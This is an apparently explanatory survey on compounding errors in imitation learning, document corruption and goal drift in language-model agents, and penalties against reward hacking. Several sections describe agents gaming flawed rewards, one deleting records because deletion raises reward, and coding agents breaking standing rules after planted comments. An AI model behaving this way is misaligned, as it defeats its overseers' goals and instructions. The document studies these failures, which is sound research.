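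The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. The state has two coordinates, x and y. Near the target, both experts keep x at exactly zero, so the recordings show how they handle y but not how they would correct an error in x. The learner still has to react to x somehow. Call its reaction k, so that it adds k·x to the next value of x. With one choice of the construction's parameter, an error in x is then multiplied at every step by

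- 1.2 + k in system A,
- −0.95 + k in system B.

Errors shrink only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. System A therefore needs k between −2.2 and −0.2, and system B needs k between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges don't overlap, and the learner cannot tell which system it is in. The best compromise, k = −0.125, gives multipliers of 1.075 and −1.075, which enlarge an error almost 1,400-fold in 100 steps.

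Doing nothing would be safe in both systems. In system A, the influence of y on x limits errors, but the expert's actions cancel that influence, and a learner that copies them cancels it too. The initial error in x comes from another part of the state space, where the expert's actions follow a curve that a finite number of recordings cannot determine exactly.

More complex policies can escape this construction. For example, a policy that alternates between k = −1.2 and k = 0.95 sets x to zero within two steps in either system. But if the environment may be unstable without the expert and the state has enough dimensions, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

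Better data can solve the problem if it contains small deviations in every direction, because the learner can then see how the expert corrects them. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that with such data, the error of simple imitation grows at most linearly with T, even in environments that are unstable without the expert. One way to get more varied data is to add random noise to the expert's actions during recording. Zhang and colleagues prove that this prevents exponential compounding without the repeated expert queries that DAgger requires. In their simulation of a humanoid robot, adding noise also worked more reliably than DAgger, whose early policies sometimes produced poor runs to learn from.

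Foster's result and Simchowitz's are compatible because Foster's bound depends on the chance of any disagreement with the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner may predict a continuous action to within an average error of 1/n and still never match it exactly. The chance of disagreement is then 100%, which makes Foster's bound uninformative. Rounding the actions to a grid would make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors could themselves compound. Walker2d's steady results show that errors don't always grow exponentially with continuous actions. Those results need an explanation other than Foster's bound, perhaps that the expert's recordings contain enough small corrections.

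### Does action chunking reduce compounding?

Most robots trained by imitation now use action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several before it observes the state again. In a stable environment, deviations can fade during this time without the policy reacting to them wrongly. Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking prevents exponential compounding if the chunks are long enough and the environment is stable on its own.

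In practice, chunking may instead help mainly because human demonstrators' actions depend on information the policy can't see. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) varied how many predicted actions a simulated robot carried out before looking again, from 1 to 15. The policies saw only the two most recent camera frames. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best with an intermediate number of actions on all four tasks, which included attaching a leg to a table. Policies trained on automated experts whose actions depended only on information the policy could see did best when they looked again after every action or nearly every one. In the table task, adding hidden pauses and repeated movements to the automated expert made longer execution useful again.

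A policy that sees only two frames cannot tell how long it has been pausing. If it chooses a new action at every step, it may keep pausing indefinitely. Committing to a longer sequence of actions avoids this because the sequence extends past the pause to the next movement.

Zeng and colleagues also tested compounding on the table task. With only 100 demonstrations from the automated expert without hidden behavior, the best number of actions was four, which suggests that compounding mattered. The best number changed little between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, or after three rounds of a DAgger variant in which a person marked where each failed run needed correction. Giving the policy more memory helped more. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden behavior, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and looked again within four actions succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6%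 for the best two-frame policy.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found a larger role for compounding but rejected the usual explanation for why chunking helps, that it leaves the policy fewer decisions to get wrong. They trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. On some tasks, a policy that made a new decision at every step, using an observation from several steps earlier, did at least as well as chunking. It made as many decisions as an ordinary policy, so fewer decisions cannot be the reason. On other tasks, delay alone did not explain the whole benefit, but choosing the delay at random at each step matched chunking throughout. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that mixing predictions from observations of different ages makes the policy more robust, much as averaging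 several models does.

Zhang and colleagues found that chunking still helped on one task where the expert used no hidden information. Zeng and colleagues suspect the cause was either a small training set or the removal of the expert's failed runs. Removing those runs can make the remaining actions depend on hidden information even if the expert didn't use it. Compounding therefore seems to matter most when data is scarce. With more data, failures caused by missing memory can be mistaken for compounding.

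### Random and directed deviations

In the feedback table, every new error points in the same direction. If the errors are equally large but have random signs, many cancel. The next table compares the two cases after 100 steps, using the standard deviation as the typical size for random errors.

| Factor a | All errors in the same direction | Random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10e | 2.3e |
| 1 | 100e | 10e |
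| 1.05 | 2,610e | 411e |

When a is 1, the total of random errors grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps it is typically 100e, compared with 10,000e if every error is in the same direction.

Errors can push in the same direction without anyone intending it. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system built for their proof and compared trained policies with random actions. The random actions caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and the random actions ended up doing better than every trained policy. An ordinary imitator reacted to each deviation in the same wrong way, so its errors reinforced one another. Its performance in the simulation got worse during training even as its predictions of the expert's actions improved.

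An optimizer that gains from deviating can do more damage than random deviation would, because it also selects which deviations to make. Suppose an agent may depart from its base policy with a probability of 0.1% per step, and only one of 100 possible wrong actions deletes the records permanently. If it picks among them at random, it loses the records in about 1% of 1,000-step runs. If deletion raises its reward, training can shift the whole 0.1% to that one action, and the agent loses the records in 63% of runs under the same per-step limit, as in the trap example. Reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward while doing worse by the true one, is a deviation of this kind.

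Directed deviations also make some kinds of recovery unreliable. The definition of u assumes that the expert takes over after a mistake, but an agent that benefits from the mistake may never correct it, even if the correction is easy. Backups that someone else restores still help, as long as the agent cannot interfere with them. Stability in the environment also protects against directed errors. If a stays at 0.9 whatever the agent does, and each new error is at most e, the errors can never push x beyond 10e. Cancellation does not protect against directed errors, because it depends on the errors being random.

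### Questions to ask about a system

- How long does it take to undo the worst single mistake, and does that depend on the agent's cooperation?
- If a tester plants a small error, does it shrink or grow over a run as long as those in real use?
- Did the training data show how to correct the agent's own mistakes, or only how an expert avoids them?
- Is the reported error rate a rate per step or the chance of any error in a whole run?
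- Can the agent match the right action exactly, or only approximate it?
- Does the agent have the history it needs to choose the next action?
- Does anything that the agent is trained to maximize increase when it deviates?

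## How much do language-model agents drift over long tasks?

In a large test from April 2026, three of the strongest language models of the time damaged 19% to 29% of a document's content over 20 edits. Other experiments have measured how many simple steps a model can complete without a mistake, and whether an agent keeps to its assigned goal when its surroundings push it toward another.

### How DELEGATE-52 works

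*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, 5 to 10 editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require.

Each task is paired with a second instruction that reverses it. In one accounting environment, the model splits a nonprofit's ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one ledger sorted by date. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers can measure the damage without writing a correct answer for each edit.

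A run consists of 10 round trips, or 20 edits. Environments with fewer than 10 tasks repeat them in a new order. Each edit starts a new session in which the model receives only the current files and the instruction. An error can therefore affect later edits only through the document, and the model can't compare a changed document with the original.

For each field, a program converts documents into structured data and scores how similar they are. A recipe's score depends 40% on its ingredients, 40% on its steps and 20% on its tips. Rewriting 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms doesn't change the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it. General-purpose measures were much less reliable. Even GPT 5.4's scores as a judge had a correlation of only 0.47 with the programs' scores on hard cases.

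The method can't show which of the two edits in a round trip caused an error. It also rewards a model for making a simpler change than requested, because a simpler change is easier to undo. A language model that reviewed a sample of the edits classified 16.7% as only partly carried out, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

### How quickly documents got worse

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The last column of this table shows what each model would have scored if every round trip had preserved the same share of the remaining content as the first did.

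| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, with equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | under 0.1% |

Early scores separate strong models from weak ones, but they don't reliably predict how models with similar scores will compare later. The five best models after two edits were also the five best at the end. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5, however, were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

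All six models in the table declined more slowly than equal losses would predict. For GPT 5.4, the prediction is 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%, and the actual score was 71.5%. One reason is that the tasks repeat. In a separate test, GPT 5.4 fell from 94.0% to 87.1% when it repeated a single task ten times, but from 94.7% to 66.9% when it cycled through different ones. Most of the damage from a task seems to occur the first time the model does it. This fits the main test, where GPT 5.4 was less than five points above the prediction after five round trips, and most of the gap opened in the second half, when many tasks were repeats. With ten different tasks per environment, the final scores would probably have been lower.

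Differences between documents also slow the average decline. If half the documents never lost anything and the other half kept 88.6% of their content in each round trip, the average after one round trip would be 94.3%, the same as GPT 5.4's. After ten it would be 65%, because the fragile documents would have lost most of their content while the others remained intact.

A third possible reason applies mainly to weak models, which tend to delete content, whereas the strongest models mostly alter it. Deletions shorten the document, and shorter documents are easier to edit. In a test on five fields, GPT 5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens over 20 edits, and 59.9% of documents ten times as long.

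Even with a slower decline, the documents kept getting worse. GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 edits to 58.7% after 100. Irrelevant files also did more harm over time. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits but by 6.3 points after 20.

### Rare, large errors

The average curves look smooth, but individual runs do not. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical error. Such errors caused 81% of GPT 5.4's total losses and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Many other round trips were almost perfect.

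| Model | Runs with a critical error within 2 edits | Within 10 | Within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 26.6% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7% | 40.4% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 13.9% | 42.5% | 55.2% |

If every round trip had carried GPT 5.4's initial risk of 13.9%, about 78% of its runs would have had a critical error by the end. Only 55.2% did, which again suggests that repeated tasks are safer, or that some documents are much easier than others.

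Per-step limits would work better against this pattern than against the ledger that grows by 1% with each edit. The drops in an average GPT 5.4 run added up to 32.7 points, of which 26.4 came from critical errors. A check that blocked every round trip with a loss of 10 points or more would have left a loss of only about 6 points, assuming the blocked edits did no other harm. But the benchmark can measure the loss only because every edit has an inverse and every field has its own scoring program. An ordinary user has neither, and spot checks of a few edits could easily miss the damaging one.

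### Tools, Python and newer models

The four GPT models tested with tools scored about 6 points lower on average after 20 edits than they did without them. GPT 5.4 lost the least, finishing at 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without. In principle, tools should help because a model can change one line with a short program instead of rewriting the whole file, but the models still wrote out many of the files themselves. Using tools also meant that they had to read two to five times as much text.

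The software that connected the models to their tools was basic. Microsoft, the researchers' employer, describes the benchmark in a follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, as a stress test with little human checking, and points out that commercial systems can add verification and field-specific tools. That is a fair limit on what the scores mean, although the follow-up doesn't measure how much such additions help.

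Python code was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved it with almost no loss, whereas even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models also did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose. Laban and colleagues link this to training, since developers can check code automatically and reward a model for getting it right.

Stronger models have since replaced those tested in DELEGATE-52, so its percentages are probably out of date. Progress was already fast, with GPT 5.4 scoring 71.5% and a version of GPT 4o released 16 months earlier scoring 14.7%. A different test, by the data company Snorkel AI, includes newer models and tracks code quality through a series of checkpoints. By its strictest measure, GPT 6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol solved only about 14% to 16% of checkpoints. Preserving existing Python code is evidently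 much easier than developing a program over many stages, but Snorkel's scores don't show how quickly the code got worse, so they can't be compared with DELEGATE-52's.

### From accuracy per step to length of task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculated how long a task a model can complete if each step is right with probability p and a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing H steps is then pᴴ. If the required success rate is s, the longest possible task is

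H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance at about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. These figures assume that errors are independent, that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself.

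To test whether accuracy stays constant, the researchers used a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without first reasoning in writing, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

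Accuracy also fell as the runs went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted only new mistakes and ignored the effect of earlier ones on the total. To find out why, they replaced the models' previous answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With an error-free history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. It probably happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a history full of errors makes further errors more likely.

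Larger models were just as vulnerable, but models trained to reason before answering were not. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old answers from the history reduced the problem in models that did not reason.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up the numbers for 2,176 words at once with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude-4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words.

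Self-conditioning of this kind cannot explain the losses in DELEGATE-52, because each edit starts a new session with no record of the model's earlier answers. The document still carries over between sessions, including the damage from earlier edits.

Some long runs fail suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop of confused behavior in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's working memory was. They resemble a trap state, except that the agent's own behavior keeps it there.

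### Drift away from an assigned goal

An agent can carry out every step competently and still stop pursuing its goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions were either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news articles and emails that favored the other goal but contained no order to change.

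The drift score compares a run without pressure to a run with pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal in the first run and 60% in the second, the score is 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. Telling the agent to completely ignore the competing goal greatly reduced the drift.

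In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits for a while and then return to minimizing emissions. The agents drifted more by failing to act than by acting wrongly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks after the switch but often failed to sell the old ones, although its instructions required it to. This problem would have shown up in a check of the portfolio but hardly at all in a check of each purchase.

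*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment, which had used 2024 models, with newer ones, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When firmly instructed to maximize profits, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They were much less reliable when they took over a run in which an older model, GPT-4o mini, had already drifted. Several continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. After a 32-step first phase, most of the models invested new money correctly but kept the wrong stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought.

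Much of this drift may come from agents imitating their earlier behavior. Arike and colleagues found little drift when they replaced the agent's history with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift increased when they replaced only the agent's own replies with nonsense, which suggests that the agent was copying the pattern of its replies. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. Drift also depends on the setting. When Menon and colleagues had agents rank patients in a simulated emergency room, most of the newer models recovered from the drift they inherited.

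Goal drift still has no standard measure, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out, so scores from different experiments are hard to compare. Drift is also hard to notice while it is happening because, according to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it develops gradually from actions that each look plausible.

### Accidents and trained preferences

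Researchers can separate accidental drift from drift toward something the agent was trained to value by also testing the agent with the instructions reversed. An agent that drifts by accident should break both versions at similar rates if they are equally difficult. If it breaks only one, it probably has a trained preference for the other.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents for drift in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Each agent worked through 12 programming tasks under a standing rule that favored one value over another, such as speed over security. In half of the experiments, the code comments included arguments against the rule. The researchers ran each experiment ten times.

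GPT-5 mini showed the clearest difference between pressure toward security and pressure toward speed. One rule told it to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of repeating it before sensitive operations. Under pressure from comments about security, it broke the rule more and more often, reaching 100% of runs by the ninth task. When the rule favored security and the comments favored speed, it showed no comparable drift. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini also drifted toward privacy when told to export users' personal data, but not away from it. Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite, giving up privacy for more useful data.

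To help identify accidents, a simple program recorded every broken rule, and another language model looked for signs that the agent had broken it on purpose. In one experiment without hostile comments, the program found a growing number of violations but the language model found no matching intent. Saebo and colleagues conclude that these violations may have been failures of ability. But in GPT-5 mini's drift toward security, both methods found the same rise to 100%.

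The experiments tested the agents' values through their behavior and did not vary their training, so the results don't prove where the preferences came from. Not all such drift is undesirable. Some of the comments looked like notices from security reviewers or lawyers, and a human programmer might also have stopped exporting personal data after reading them. But anyone who can add a comment to the code can fake such a notice and use an agent's good values to make it disobey legitimate instructions.

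## Does keeping each action close to a trusted policy prevent reward hacking?

In general, keeping each action close to a trusted policy doesn't prevent reward hacking, because an agent can exploit a flawed reward by changing each action only slightly and letting the effects build up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that agents with a penalty on changes in action probabilities did no better than the base policy. A penalty on changes in the states the agent visits produced much better patient outcomes. For chatbots that write a single response, the two penalties are equivalent.

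### The penalty in language-model training

Developers often train language models on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's choices between responses. A language model that only maximizes this score tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective for prompts x and responses y:

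maximize E[ r(x, y) − β · KL( π(· | x), π₀(· | x) ) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, π₀ is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. Trainers often estimate the penalty one token at a time, as β · ln(π/π₀) for each token the model wrote. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 1% and the trained model gives it 10%, the penalty for that token is 2.3β. Trainers usually add the score only at the end of the response.

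*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the best policy under this objective as the reference policy tilted toward high-scoring responses. The probability of each response is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose the reference model writes a sensible response 99.9% of the time and a nonsensical one 0.1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores the nonsense one point higher. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the trained model writes nonsense 0.27% of the time. With β = 0.2 it does so 13% of the time, and with β = 0.1, 96%. The penalty therefore makes the hack less frequent without ruling it out, and how much less frequent depends on the weight. Only responses that the reference model never writes are ruled out at every positive weight.

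This penalty differs from the limits on individual training updates, which compare the model with its latest version. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses both, with one KL term for the distance from the initial model and another for the distance from the latest one. Some developers have dropped the penalty for distance from the initial model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

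### Proxies that work until an agent optimizes them

We need to define a reasonable proxy before we can say when a penalty prevents reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues use the example of a highway where an agent controls a few of the cars. The designers want short commutes, so they reward the agent for a high average speed. With ordinary drivers, this proxy works well because faster traffic gets people home sooner. But an agent that maximizes average speed stops a car on the on-ramp and blocks everyone behind it. Traffic on the highway then flows freely, while the blocked drivers' commutes grow without limit.

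A reward is an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The two rewards can still differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches, such as a permanently blocked on-ramp. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Learned rewards can meet the definition too. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's behavior is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward on that behavior is at least 0.9. The model needs to be accurate only on behavior like that in its training data.

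### A guarantee based on visited states

Let G be the agent's gain in true reward over the base policy and H its gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. Theorem 5.1 of the paper then gives

G ≥ ( H − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ) / r

The proof splits the proxy into a useful part and an error. Write z for the true reward and w for the proxy, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Then

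w = r · z + u

where u is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Its variance under the base policy is 1 − r². The agent's proxy gain H is therefore r · G plus the agent's average of u. Since u averages zero under the base policy, the agent can raise that average only by visiting states and actions with different frequencies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the increase is at most the standard deviation of u times √χ². Subtracting this maximum from H and dividing by r gives the theorem.

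For example, let r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25. The error can then add at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the proxy gain. If the proxy gain is 0.45, the true gain is at least (0.45 − 0.3) / 0.8, or about 0.19. If the proxy gain is 0.2, the lower bound on the true gain is −0.125, so the agent may be worse than the base policy.

The theorem suggests training the policy to maximize the proxy reward minus λ · √χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. The base policy has zero gain and zero divergence. A policy that actually maximizes this objective must do at least as well, so its true reward cannot be lower than the base policy's.

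However, there may be no policy for which the bound guarantees an improvement. The proxy gain H can never exceed √χ², and the bound is positive only when H is more than √(1 − r²) times this maximum. That threshold is 60% of the maximum for r = 0.8 and about 95% for r = 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments in which some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, but the bound is never positive. If an improvement requires a state the base policy never visits or an action it never takes, χ² is infinite.

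### Why action penalties give no such guarantee

Theorem A.5 in the same paper shows that replacing occupancy measures with action probabilities removes the guarantee. The theorem covers KL, chi-squared and every other divergence of the same family, with any increasing function applied to the average penalty. For each such penalty and each correlation r below 1, there is an environment in which a policy improves the penalized objective but earns less true reward than the base policy.

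The environment has four states. With r = 0.5, three quarters of runs start in one of two states that the agent can't leave, where the true and proxy rewards agree. Almost all the others start in a good state, which has a true reward of +1 and a proxy reward of −1. At each step there, the agent either stays or moves permanently to a bad state, where the rewards are reversed. The base policy moves with 1% probability per step, and the agent doubles this to 2%. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

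| | Base policy | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per step of leaving the good state | 1% | 2% |
| Occupancy of the good state | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Occupancy of the bad state | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Average true reward | 0 | −0.083 |
| Average proxy reward | 0 | +0.083 |

The KL divergence between the action probabilities in the good state is

0.02 · ln(0.02 / 0.01) + 0.98 · ln(0.98 / 0.99) ≈ 0.0039 nats

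The agent incurs this penalty only while it is in the good state, so its average penalty is 0.083 × 0.0039, or about 0.00033 nats, yet it moves a third more weight onto the bad state. The designer would need a penalty weight above about 254 to remove the incentive for this change. With γ = 0.999 and a base policy that leaves the good state 0.1% of the time, the agent can again double its rate of leaving, and the required penalty weight rises to about 2,580. For any penalty weight, there is some γ close enough to 1 that the change is still worthwhile for the agent.

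The penalty from Theorem 5.1 does prevent the change. In the first version of the example, √χ² is about 0.168 and λ is 0.87, so the penalty is 0.145, which is larger than the proxy gain of 0.083.

The problem arises partly because the action penalty is averaged over the run. If the designer penalized the discounted sum instead, the required weight would be about 2.5 with γ = 0.99 and about 2.6 with γ = 0.999. This matches the chain rule for KL, under which the sum of the per-step divergences limits how far the states can drift. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against putting a fixed weight on the average per-step divergence, but a weaker one against limiting the total over the whole run.

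### Estimating the distance between visited states

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the distance between occupancy measures with a discriminator, a neural network trained to predict whether a given state-action pair came from the agent or the base policy. If the training data has equal amounts from both, and nine out of ten pairs of a certain kind come from the agent, then the agent visits those pairs nine times as often as the base policy. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of this ratio.

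Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats five steps:

1. Run the agent and the base policy and record their trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator to tell them apart.
3. Estimate χ² as the average ratio over the agent's own states and actions, minus 1.
4. Reduce the proxy reward of each state and action by λ/√χ² times its ratio.
5. Train the agent on the reduced rewards with proximal policy optimization.

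The agent thus pays more for going where the base policy rarely goes, even if it gets there through a series of ordinary actions.

In practice the estimates can be unstable, so ORPO caps the penalty and ignores the most extreme 1% of ratios at each end when it estimates χ². Without the cap, numerical errors stopped the training. But the cap also limits the penalty for states that the base policy never visits, where the theory requires an infinite one.

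The discriminator also has weaknesses. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that ORPO gave it too few training updates, and that agents still visited some states and actions that the base policy never did. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced these visits. In two of the environments, Liu, Sun and Zheng detected no such visits by any agent, but warn that the discriminator may have missed rare ones.

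The idea of limiting visited states is older than its use against reward hacking. In *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization*, Touati, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argued that limits on action probabilities might not keep training stable in long tasks. They also trained a network to estimate how far the states visited by each policy were from those visited by the policy just before it, whereas ORPO always compares the agent with the same base policy. This difference matters for reward hacking because a long series of small updates can take an agent far from the policy it started with.

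### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks, each with a proxy that an unrestricted agent exploits:

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
- In pandemic control, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost. The base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used.
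- In glucose control, the agent doses insulin, and the proxy emphasizes the cost of the insulin instead of the patient's health. The base policy imitates an existing controller.
- In the chatbot task, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy for one with 8 billion. The base policy is a small language model trained on example responses.
- In the tomato gridworld, a robot waters plants, but standing in a sprinkler makes all of them look watered. The base policy was trained on the true reward and then given a 10% chance of acting at random.

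The table shows the true reward, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five training runs with the best penalty weight. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
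| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-only KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State-only chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

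The difference is clearest in glucose control. None of the 14 weights for the action KL penalty gave a better median than the base policy, and the weakest penalties did almost nothing to prevent the hack. The state-action chi-squared penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward.

In pandemic control, action penalties again left the agent performing about as well as the base policy. Penalties on visited states prevented the hack and raised performance, but even the best of them achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

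The traffic results are less favorable to state penalties. Both action penalties scored only slightly below the best. The state-only chi-squared penalty barely improved on the base policy. The state-only KL penalty had a good median, but its standard deviation was 22.6, so at least one of the five runs went badly wrong. Theorem 5.1 covers state-only penalties only if the rewards don't depend on the action.

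A weak state penalty can also be worse than no penalty. In the tomato gridworld, agents without a penalty scored 2.35, but those with the two weakest state-action chi-squared penalties scored 0.53 and 0.60. At the next weight up, the median rose to 9.04. In glucose control, the agent with the strongest penalty scored −113.3, far below the base policy's −72.6. A strong penalty should in theory keep the agent close to the base policy, so errors in the discriminator or in the agent's training must have caused the difference.

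Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weights by looking at the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. Liu and colleagues point this out and train against the worst true reward that is consistent with the assumed correlation. In the notation above, their bound is

G ≥ r · H − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − H²)

For the earlier example with r = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and H = 0.45, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.19 to 0.23. Their agents also had better worst-case scores than ORPO's. But the method needs a value for r, which nobody can measure because it is a correlation with an unknown reward. They picked the values of r with the best worst-case results, from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

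### Chatbots and agents with tools

The chatbot column has no separate results for state penalties because they would match those for action penalties. If a whole response counts as a single action, the only state is the prompt, and the model has no influence on which prompts arrive. The occupancy of a prompt and response is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given that prompt. The prompt's probability cancels in a comparison of two models. Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Lemma A.6 that the action and occupancy divergences are then equal, whether one uses KL, chi-squared or another divergence in the same family.

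The choice between KL and chi-squared still matters, because chi-squared much more heavily penalizes responses that the reference model almost never writes. In the chatbot experiment, the two penalties had similar medians, but one of the five KL runs ended in reward hacking. A language-model judge preferred that run's responses to the base policy's only 12% of the time. The worst chi-squared run won 52% of its comparisons.

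Lemma A.7 covers models that treat each token as a separate action. It has two conditions: the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Plain text generation meets both for any given prompt, because the state is the text so far and contains every earlier choice. The KL divergence between the occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the per-token divergences:

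KL(μ, μ₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · KL( π(· | sₜ), π₀(· | sₜ) ) ]

The usual factor of 1 − γ is missing because a changed token stays in the text. A change at step t affects the state at that step and every later one, and the weights of those steps add up to γᵗ. The lemma holds only for KL.

An agent that uses tools usually meets neither condition. A search can return different results on different days, and a bookkeeper can reach the same balance through many different sequences of entries. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore expect the two penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

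For such agents, the sum of the action divergences can greatly overstate how far the outside state drifts. Suppose an agent words its notes slightly differently from the base policy, adding 0.004 nats of divergence for each of 1,000 tokens. The total is 4 nats, though no balance in the ledger has changed. The same 4 nats would let the agent always take an action that the base policy takes in only 1.8% of runs, such as deleting a file. Loosening the penalty to allow harmless rewording therefore also allows harmful actions. A penalty on the states of the ledger could distinguish between the two.

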